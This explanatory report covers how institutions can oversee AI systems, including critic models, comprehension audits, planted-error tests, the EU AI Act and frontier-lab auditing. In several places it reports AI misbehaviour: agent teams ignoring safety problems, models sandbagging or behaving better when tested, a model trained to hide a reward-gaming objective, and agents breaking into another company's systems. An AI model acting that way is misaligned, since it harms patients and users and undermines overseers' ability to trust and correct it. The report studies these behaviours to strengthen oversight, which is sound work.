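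More capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. This is encouraging for debate, because persuasiveness did not seem to grow with general ability. The experiments were simple, however. The researchers told models to behave badly, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may act differently. Another AI model decided whether an escape had succeeded. The percentages are better evidence of the direction of the trend than of how often a bank's or a ministry's checks would fail.

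### Judging work that has no answer key

The studies above all used questions with known answers so that the judges could be scored. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgements closer to the ministry's hardest ones. AI models had to say which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and the test compared their choices with those of experienced researchers.

People often disagree about such things too. At first, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. The figure rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and only strong preferences were counted. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and they estimate that a researcher would agree with the preferred answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

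The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and if a dozen models guessed, there is more than a one in three chance that at least one of them would. Almost all the other models, including some that led on other tests, scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

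The comparison may be a little unfair to the models, since people could discuss the proposals and change their minds. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research is worth doing. And 92 pairs is a small sample, with a margin of error of about ten points for each model. Still, a ministry should not assume that a model that finds faults in computer code can also identify the more sensible of two economic assumptions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

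### When every checker leaves it to another

Using several AI systems can also make each of them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

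Under the instructions, the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients used for testing, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to decide which mattered more.

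Teams gave much less weight to safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than one agent did, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of all the models, so a model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on one task, is a poor guide to how a team will behave on a different task.

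Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Each AI programmer looked after its own part. Teams were less likely to test whether the finished program was safe, and an agent that noticed a problem was more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job, although each agent was arguably following its instructions.

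Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what the whole system had to achieve to be safe and put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program. Putting one agent in charge worked fairly well on its own, but the written document alone helped only a little.

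A ministry could have the same problem with an AI forecaster, an AI critic and a team of economists. The forecaster's supplier may rely on the critic to catch mistakes, the critic may check only the tables it receives, and the economists may assume both systems have worked correctly. Someone should be responsible for checking the whole forecast and have the power to hold it back.

### What a second model is worth

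A critic is most useful for deciding where people should look. Suppose 10 of the forecast's 100 judgements are badly wrong, and the economists have time to examine 15 judgements properly. If they choose at random, they can expect to find one or two of the errors. If they instead examine 15 judgements flagged by a critic, made up of six errors and nine sound judgements, they can find six.

A critic that shares many of the forecaster's mistakes would be much less useful. For example, it might flag only two of the ten errors while raising the same nine false alarms.

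| | Critic with different weaknesses | Critic with similar weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements flagged | 15 | 11 |
| Errors among those flagged | 6 | 2 |
| Chance that an unflagged judgement is wrong | 4.7% | 9.0% |

Before the ministry bought either critic, each judgement had a 10% chance of being wrong. If a critic with similar weaknesses finds no fault with a judgement, that chance falls only to 9%, which should barely reassure the economists. If the better critic finds no fault, the chance roughly halves, which is useful but still leaves four errors in the forecast.

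The ministry can estimate these numbers before it signs a contract. It could give each critic several old forecasts whose mistakes the economists now understand, and count the mistakes and false alarms each critic reports. The forecasts should be recent enough that the critic did not learn the outcomes in training. The economists should take the same test without help. If they find as many mistakes as the critic, Elasky's results suggest that the critic will add little. The ministry could also insert a few false objections into the critic's reports to see whether the economists check them or accept them.

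A critic from a different supplier is a sensible starting point, although the leaderboard studies found that models from different companies can still share many mistakes. One independent critique of each judgement is probably a better use of effort than several rounds of argument, at least where the economists can check the objections. If the objection is that a spending assumption relies on a survey from before the last recession, an economist can look up the survey's date. If the objection is only that the assumption seems too optimistic, there is nothing to look up, and the TASTE results give little reason to prefer the critic's judgement to the forecaster's. In that case the ministry can widen the forecast's margin of error to cover both views.

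## Testing whether staff still understand the work

Proof checkers, random checks and AI critics all leave some work to people, such as reading a definition, choosing what to question or weighing an objection. For example, an economist who looks up the date of a survey also needs to know why a recession since then would make the survey misleading. An institution can test whether its staff can still do this work.

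### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin and colleagues define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum understanding that oversight requires. The threshold depends on the person's role and how they use AI. It has three dimensions: verification (checking an output), reconstruction (rebuilding the reasoning behind it under time pressure, without an AI summary) and boundary awareness (recognising when to stop and escalate a case).

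Strength in one dimension does not make up for weakness in another. An economist might notice that the finance ministry's forecast has employment rising while income tax receipts fall, but would not know which assumption to question without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind the forecast.

Lin and colleagues think oversight collapses suddenly when staff understanding falls below a threshold. While the AI system works normally, the work gets done despite what people have forgotten, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but the paper has no data showing that the decline is sudden rather than gradual. It also gives no unit for measuring understanding and no pass mark.

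An institution therefore has to set its own standard. Lin and colleagues suggest writing down what a responsible person must be able to explain, how to test this without AI, and what would count as failure. For corporation tax, the ministry might decide that two economists must be able to explain how company profits turn into tax receipts. They could show this by forecasting one quarter from old data without the model. It would be a sign of failure if an economist could explain why a figure had changed only by asking the model again.

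### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues propose a full procedure for testing understanding, called a comprehension audit. They designed it for leading AI companies, which already hand much of their research to AI. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The person could do this without understanding the result.

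The audit examines the people responsible for a "contribution", a piece of work that changes what the company makes or believes. This could be an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains a model. Whoever directed the work answers for all of it, however much of it AI did. The audit has six steps:

1. Selection. Independent auditors with specialist knowledge follow the company's work. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team producing more code with fewer review comments.
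2. Preparation. The auditors study the code, records and results and plan their questions, without telling the people responsible.
3. Short notice. The team learns of the audit and has to attend a meeting before it has time to make up for missing knowledge. If the meeting does not happen in time, the work goes on hold.
4. Oral examination. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
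5. Grading. The auditors grade the team's understanding and write a report, which the team can ask them to correct.
6. Response. The team closes any gaps or appeals to a review board.

How much the team has to know depends on the subject:

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
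| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour |

Each important question needs at least one person who can answer it, but it doesn't have to be the same person each time. Nobody has to explain more about the inner workings of AI models than the field understands.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it closes certain gaps by a deadline, or fail. A team fails if it is seriously ignorant about even one important part of the work. The company must then stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. These restrictions stay in place during an appeal. The review board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team can't use the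 appeal to gain time to study.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built a program that tests versions of an AI model and automatically promotes the best. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any test that stops early. An auditor asks to see where it does this. The code instead fills in the missing results with the median from completed tests, so a version with an unfinished test could be promoted. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

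In the other case, an engineer ran a test twice because the first result looked odd. The engineer never found the cause and cannot justify leaving out the first result, but can explain what happened, the possible causes and the decision to move on. The team passes because the audit is meant to catch missing understanding rather than poor scientific judgement, though a strict auditor might well fail it.

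### How many audits are enough?

Suppose the team responsible does not understand a fraction f of an organisation's work. If auditors choose one piece at random, the chance that they pick one the team does understand is 1 − f. The chance of this happening n times in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability p, the auditors need

(1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − p.

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

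n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f),

rounded up to a whole number. If a quarter of the work is not understood and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding a case, n is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) ≈ 16.01, so they need 17 audits. If 5% is not understood, they need 90.

| Share of work not understood | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
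| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors choose work at random and that failures are independent. Auditing several pieces of one team's work can break these assumptions, though it may save time because the auditors only have to learn about one team. Suppose there are four teams of the same size, and one understands none of its work while the others understand all of theirs. Seventeen audits of a single randomly chosen team would miss the problem 75% of the time. Seventeen audits spread at random over all the work would miss it less than 1% of the time.

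The formula also assumes that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. If it does so only 60% of the time, the effective failure rate drops from 25% to 15%, and the auditors need 29 audits instead of 17.

If a team passes 17 audits in a row, the auditors can be 95% confident that the share of work it doesn't understand is below about 16%, but they can't rule out a smaller share. Doing so would take more audits, and Bodkin and colleagues expect two full-time auditors to manage about two a week, so 90 audits would take them 45 weeks. If poor understanding is rare, auditors will therefore have to use warning signs as well as random selection to choose which work to audit.

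### Overrides, approval times and planted errors

An institution also needs tests that take less effort and that it can run all the time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies monitor how their officials respond to AI recommendations. One warning sign is an official who approves recommendations faster than anyone could check them. If a benefits file takes at least ten minutes to read, nobody can read more than 48 in an eight-hour day, so an official who approves 150 in that time is not reading them all.

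Another sign is the override rate, the share of recommendations that an official rejects. Caputo would treat an official who never overrides the system, or seems to do so at random, as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. But an official might accept every recommendation because every one was right. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has about a 36% chance of finding nothing to reject in 50 files, and less than a one in 20,000 chance in 500 files. To make this calculation, the agency has to know how often the system is wrong, which it often cannot tell.

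Planting errors avoids this problem, because the institution knows how many there are. Lin and colleagues suggest putting faults into code for programmers to diagnose, and mistakes into patient records for doctors to find. Airports have long done something similar with software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray scans of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the image was a test. The test images also give screeners something to find when they might otherwise go months without seeing a real weapon.

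Suppose the ministry secretly changes 20 figures in a forecast before its economists review it, and they catch 14, or 70%. With only 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If they also find seven genuine errors, and these are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the forecast probably contained about ten genuine errors (7 / 0.7), leaving about three undiscovered. The ministry has to keep a list of the changes and reverse them all before publication.

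False alarms matter too. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out signs of a problem from everything else. Suppose two loan officers at a bank each review 200 AI recommendations, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 9 of 180 (5%) | 19 of 180 (about 11%) |
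| Override rate | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The officers have the same override rate, but Officer B might as well be choosing at random. A standard measure of the difference is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations rejected, the false alarm rate is the share of right ones rejected, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Officer A scores about 1.9 and Officer B about zero.

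Planted errors are informative only if they resemble real ones. Moving a decimal point is easy, but inventing a subtle mistake about how families respond to inflation is much harder. Nobody can plant a mistake that humans don't know enough to devise, so the test is least useful where the AI system is furthest ahead of human knowledge. The ministry can partly make up for this by reusing real mistakes in old forecasts that were discovered only later, as long as the reviewers have not seen them.

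### What Article 14 requires

The European Union will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The ministry's budget forecast probably falls outside these categories, but a bank's model for assessing personal loans falls within them. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, suppliers must provide such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

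- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

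Article 14 mostly covers how suppliers design their systems. *EU AI Act Human Oversight* points out that Article 26(2) makes the organisation using a system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. Neither article prescribes an exam for overseers.

The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into certain products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them in an amendment published in July 2026, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* summarises. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to give companies access to the technical standards they need before the rules take effect.

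Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing whether an organisation complies. In the first, an inspector uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that a bank has told its loan officers about automation bias, trained them, and provided a stop button. This is cheap, but a bank could tick every box while its officers catch no errors, because people who know about automation bias can still have it.

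Alternatively, researchers could observe the officers at work and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override the recommendations they should. Planted errors would suit this test. The test would show whether oversight works, but it takes expertise and money, and the results from one bank may not apply to another. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

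Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an empirical test, perhaps by running the test when the checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss a bank with perfect paperwork but ineffective officers, so regulators could also test a random sample of the organisations that pass the checklist.

Langer and colleagues say it is unclear how often to repeat the tests. Caputo proposes that an agency notify the public of "material" changes to its AI system, meaning those that significantly affect the system's decisions, the reasons behind them or the people they affect. The same criterion could guide retesting. A bank, for example, could retest its loan officers after each material change to its model, as well as at regular intervals.

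### Licences for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already examine people before trusting them to supervise dangerous machines. Bodkin and colleagues mention the standards for nuclear operators and pilots as parallels to their audit reports. In the United States, reactor operators must pass a written exam and an operating test, which includes work in a control-room simulator. A licence lasts six years, but operators must take an operating test every year to keep it. Trainee pilots answer an examiner's questions aloud before a flight test, and airline pilots regularly practise emergencies such as engine failure in simulators.

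Simulators help with the loss of practice that Bainbridge described. Lin and colleagues likewise call oversight a perishable skill and recommend regular drills without AI. The ministry could give its economists data from an invented banking crisis, along with a forecast that leaves out the crisis, and measure how long they take to object.

A licence shows that a person is generally competent, while a comprehension audit shows whether a team understands a particular piece of work. An institution may need both, because a well-qualified economist may not have read this quarter's forecast closely. It is also harder to examine people on AI than on reactors or aircraft. Engineers design reactors and aircraft on principles they understand, so examiners usually know the right response to a fault. Bodkin and colleagues note that much less is known about why AI systems behave as they do. A supplier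 may also replace an AI model several times between exams, while a reactor stays much the same for years.

### Cramming, blame and competition

Teams will be tempted to cram for a comprehension audit, since failing it can halt a release. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and records from the time of the work to detect cramming. They would also forbid managers to punish anyone for a failed audit, which would give people less reason to cheat. But an engineer whose answer delays a major release by a month will probably face consequences despite the policy. Still, if audits are frequent and unpredictable, understanding the work all along may be the easiest way to prepare.

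Audits may also produce scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they could not control. To avoid this, Bodkin and colleagues hold the team responsible as a group and make an executive responsible for correcting failures. Lin and colleagues argue that people should be responsible only for what they can check and change. If staff cannot reach the threshold, the institution should change how they work with the AI system, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to people who can exercise it. If a forecast turned out badly, the ministry could still misuse an economist's successful audit by citing it as proof that the economist should have known better.

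AI companies have a reason to weaken the audits, because a company that halts a release may fall behind its competitors. Bodkin and colleagues think that independent auditors and public reports would help, but that the best remedy would be a law covering every leading company. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded auditors, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work. A finance ministry has no competitors, but if halting the forecast would leave parliament without a budget by the deadline, ministers would probably ignore a failed audit unless they had another forecast to use.

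Comprehension audits also have no track record. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits at a leading AI company. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. The pilot could not halt releases.

One of the pilot's targets is for auditors to give the same rating at least 90% of the time. Auditors who pass most subjects could meet this target by chance. Two auditors who each independently passed a random 95% of the subjects they graded would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The pilot should therefore also measure how far agreement exceeds chance.

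Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found no problems, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. The organisers could ask a few people to present work they had not done, and see whether the auditors noticed.

### When nobody can explain the result

An examiner can ask staff how they know a result is correct, even when no human understands why it is true. Nobody can explain why Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis works, so every mathematician would fail an exam on its reasoning. The examiner can instead ask what exactly the formal statement says, which axioms the proof uses, which programs checked it, and whether different people wrote those programs. A mathematician who understands proof checking can find out the answers without following the proof.

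Caputo proposes a similar change for US courts, called "deference to audit". An explanation may not reflect how an AI system reached its decision, so the court would ask whether the agency had properly tested, documented and monitored the system and obtained independent verification. If so, the court would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable, but people could still challenge it by pointing to specific flaws.

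By this standard, the ministry's economists would not have to explain why the model puts the deficit at 2.8% of GDP. They would have to know:

- which of the forecast's 4,000 lines someone has verified, and how
- how accurate the model's earlier forecasts were, and whether any of them covered a recession
- which judgements the AI critic questioned, and what the economists did about it
- what evidence would make them withhold the forecast.

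Staff could memorise these answers too, so the examiner should also ask what each check would miss. For example, an economist should know that comparing the model's tax forecasts with each other would not expose a mistake that inflated them all equally. For some of the 100 judgements in the forecast, the right answer may be that nobody can check them. If the examiner counted that answer as a failure, economists would learn to bluff.

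## Outside audits of suppliers and of the institutions that use them

An economist may know which parts of the forecast nobody can check and still not know how the supplier trained the model, or whether the supplier's own tests revealed a problem. Finding out requires access to the supplier. Parliament has a similar problem with the ministry, which has an incentive to overstate how good its checks are.

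An audit of the supplier examines the company and its models, while an audit of the user examines how one institution relies on them. Each can miss problems the other would catch. If a ministry asks a well-built model about a banking crisis, and nobody has tested the model on banking crises, the fault lies with the ministry. If the supplier has accidentally trained the model to please whoever is asking, even a very careful ministry may not notice.

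### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of leading AI companies into four levels by how confident the auditor can be in the result. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the company hides |
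| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training records, past decisions, and staff in several departments | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its rules for releasing the model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
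| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, the computer hardware, and sites that several separate teams inspect at short notice | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they largely depend on the supplier not lying. A ministry that only worries its supplier is sloppy could rely on a level 2 audit, but it needs level 3 if it thinks the supplier would hide a flaw to keep the contract.

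Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because one sound part can give a false impression of the rest. For example, an auditor might test a public model thoroughly while the company's own staff use a more powerful one with fewer safeguards. At level 2, auditors also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. Findings should lapse when the facts behind them change, and the facts about an AI model may change within days or weeks.

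Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Few ministries would pay that much on their own. If 200 institutions use the same model, they could split the cost of a $1 million audit and pay $5,000 each, but any mistake the auditor made would affect all of them.

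As of January 2026, no one had gone beyond level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommended that level as a minimum for leading AI companies, with level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced. They thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of work, so auditors helped write the standards for their own field, which is hard to avoid when the field is so small.

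AI companies also hold more conventional certifications. Anthropic and OpenAI are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these audits establish whether a company has management processes. A company with excellent processes could still have a model that makes bad forecasts.

### Embedded auditors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded auditor is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company for a long period with nearly the same access as staff. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such auditors. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which alarmed many people in the field.

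In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover.

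Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of three tiers described by Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

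OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether the company would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI has to pre-approve the staff they speak to. |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success | One training run. A broader second assessment is not yet agreed. |
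| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks. No publishing of results about models that only OpenAI uses. |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out terms under which the company can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's more detailed terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

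OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

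Conversations with staff matter because people may have had worries they did not write down. But staff may be reluctant to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety project. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi thinks they could discourage others from helping assessors.

On Brundage's scale, METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to level 3, but it falls short because METR cannot see some information and the arrangement is only weeks old. The OpenAI pilots provide some of the access of level 2, but over periods as short as those of level 1. Transluce has the clearest arrangement for handling disputes. It will publish what it asked to see and whether OpenAI agreed, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

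### Reports with the evidence removed

METR had already produced a redacted report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this project, which was separate from its embedded team, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

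Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too. These two concerns do conflict, because the facts that best explain why AI research is accelerating are probably also the most useful to anyone who wants to accelerate it.

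Like Goldman's novice, readers of such a report cannot assess the evidence, so they have to judge METR by its interests and its record. METR's right to disclose redactions helps them do this, because without it they would have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

Terms for outside audits have improved since the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the account before it was published. Readers therefore could not tell whether METR had no other criticisms or had some that OpenAI did not approve.

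### What access to a model's internals adds

Auditors limited to sending a model questions learn how it answers only in the situations they think of. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or do worse to hide what it can do (sandbagging).

Auditors can do more if they have the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They can retrain a copy on a few examples of good work to see whether the model had been performing below its ability. They can also read its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In some models, researchers have found activation patterns that appear when the model treats a task as a test. If auditors suppressed such a pattern in the ministry's model and its deficit forecast became more favourable to the government, that would suggest the model had been hiding a tendency to please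 ministers. However, suppressing the pattern might also have damaged the forecast in some other way.

Weights are of little use without the tools to interpret them. Nobody can read a forecast's assumptions directly from a list of numbers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may have information that it does not report. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get the model to report this information rather than what a judge would believe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

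The AI system can predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, so the camera still shows a diamond. The system may have worked out what happened, since it had to predict how the thief's actions would affect the picture, but its owners see nothing wrong.

The owners could train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding correct answers in cases where they know the truth. The trouble is that two very different habits would earn the same rewards:

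- The system reports what it has worked out about the diamond.
- The system works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and reports that.

The two habits lead to different answers only when the person would be wrong. The people who label the training data would get these cases wrong too, so adding more examples of the same kind would not help.

The ministry's economists might ask the model whether any large company is likely to move its profits abroad next year. The model has detected signs of this in thousands of customs records. If it learned the second habit in training, it will still answer no, as a well-informed economist would. The economists will find the answer convincing because it matches what they already believe.

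Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to get a system to answer from its own picture of the world instead of predicting what a person would believe, such as penalising slow or complicated methods of answering. For each approach, they could describe a possible system in which it would fail. For example, a penalty on complexity would backfire if predicting a person's beliefs were simpler than translating the system's picture of the world into human terms. These counterexamples describe the worst case, so an approach that fails in one of them could still work on most real models.

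There is some experimental evidence that an auditor can use a model's internal activations to estimate whether a statement is true, even when the model's own answer is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then estimated whether statements were true using a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The models' answers distinguished true statements from false ones less well when "Bob" appeared, and the best probe recovered 89% of that loss. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to build it.

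So the models' activations still contained the right answers when their outputs were wrong, and an auditor with access to those activations could often recover them. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers. If an auditor builds a probe from economists' opinions, it could detect what economists think rather than the right answers.

### The search for a hidden objective

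In 2025 a team at Anthropic and other organisations tested whether auditors could discover what a model was really trying to do. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes how they prepared the model:

1. They trained it on invented documents about the scoring programs that companies use in training. The documents described 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate.
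2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general aim of pleasing the scoring program.
3. They trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

Four teams who knew none of this then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it.

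Some of the winning teams used a program that sorts a model's activations into thousands of recognisable patterns, and found patterns connected with the biases. The winners also searched the training data to explain odd behaviour they had noticed.

This is encouraging for audits at the higher levels, but there were only four teams, and the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, so the result cannot show how much each kind of access contributed. The training data may have mattered most, since it contained documents that described the biases in plain English. Nobody would have written such documents about a hidden aim that a model picked up by accident.

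### The European Commission's powers

Embedded auditors work at a company's invitation, and the company decides what they may see. The European Commission can act without the company's permission. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Next Web summarises its main powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

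The Commission can demand documents, and if these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act allows it to request access to the model's source code as well as its answers. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or take it off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

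These powers may not cover the most worrying models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and AI companies often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over such break-ins, which may soon clarify the exemption's limits.

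A legal right to inspect a model is also of little use to a regulator whose staff don't know how to do it. The Commission would recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies and their auditors.

### What national audit offices have found

National audit offices have the independence that auditors of AI companies lack. They usually report to parliament, and the ministries they audit do not choose or pay them. Their work on AI has mostly found basic problems.

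In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about each use. In 2026 the GAO was still reporting incomplete inventories. It also found that agencies were not systematically collecting and sharing what they learned from buying AI. An agency might therefore sign a contract that gives it no right to test a model, even though another agency had already found the same problem in its own contract.

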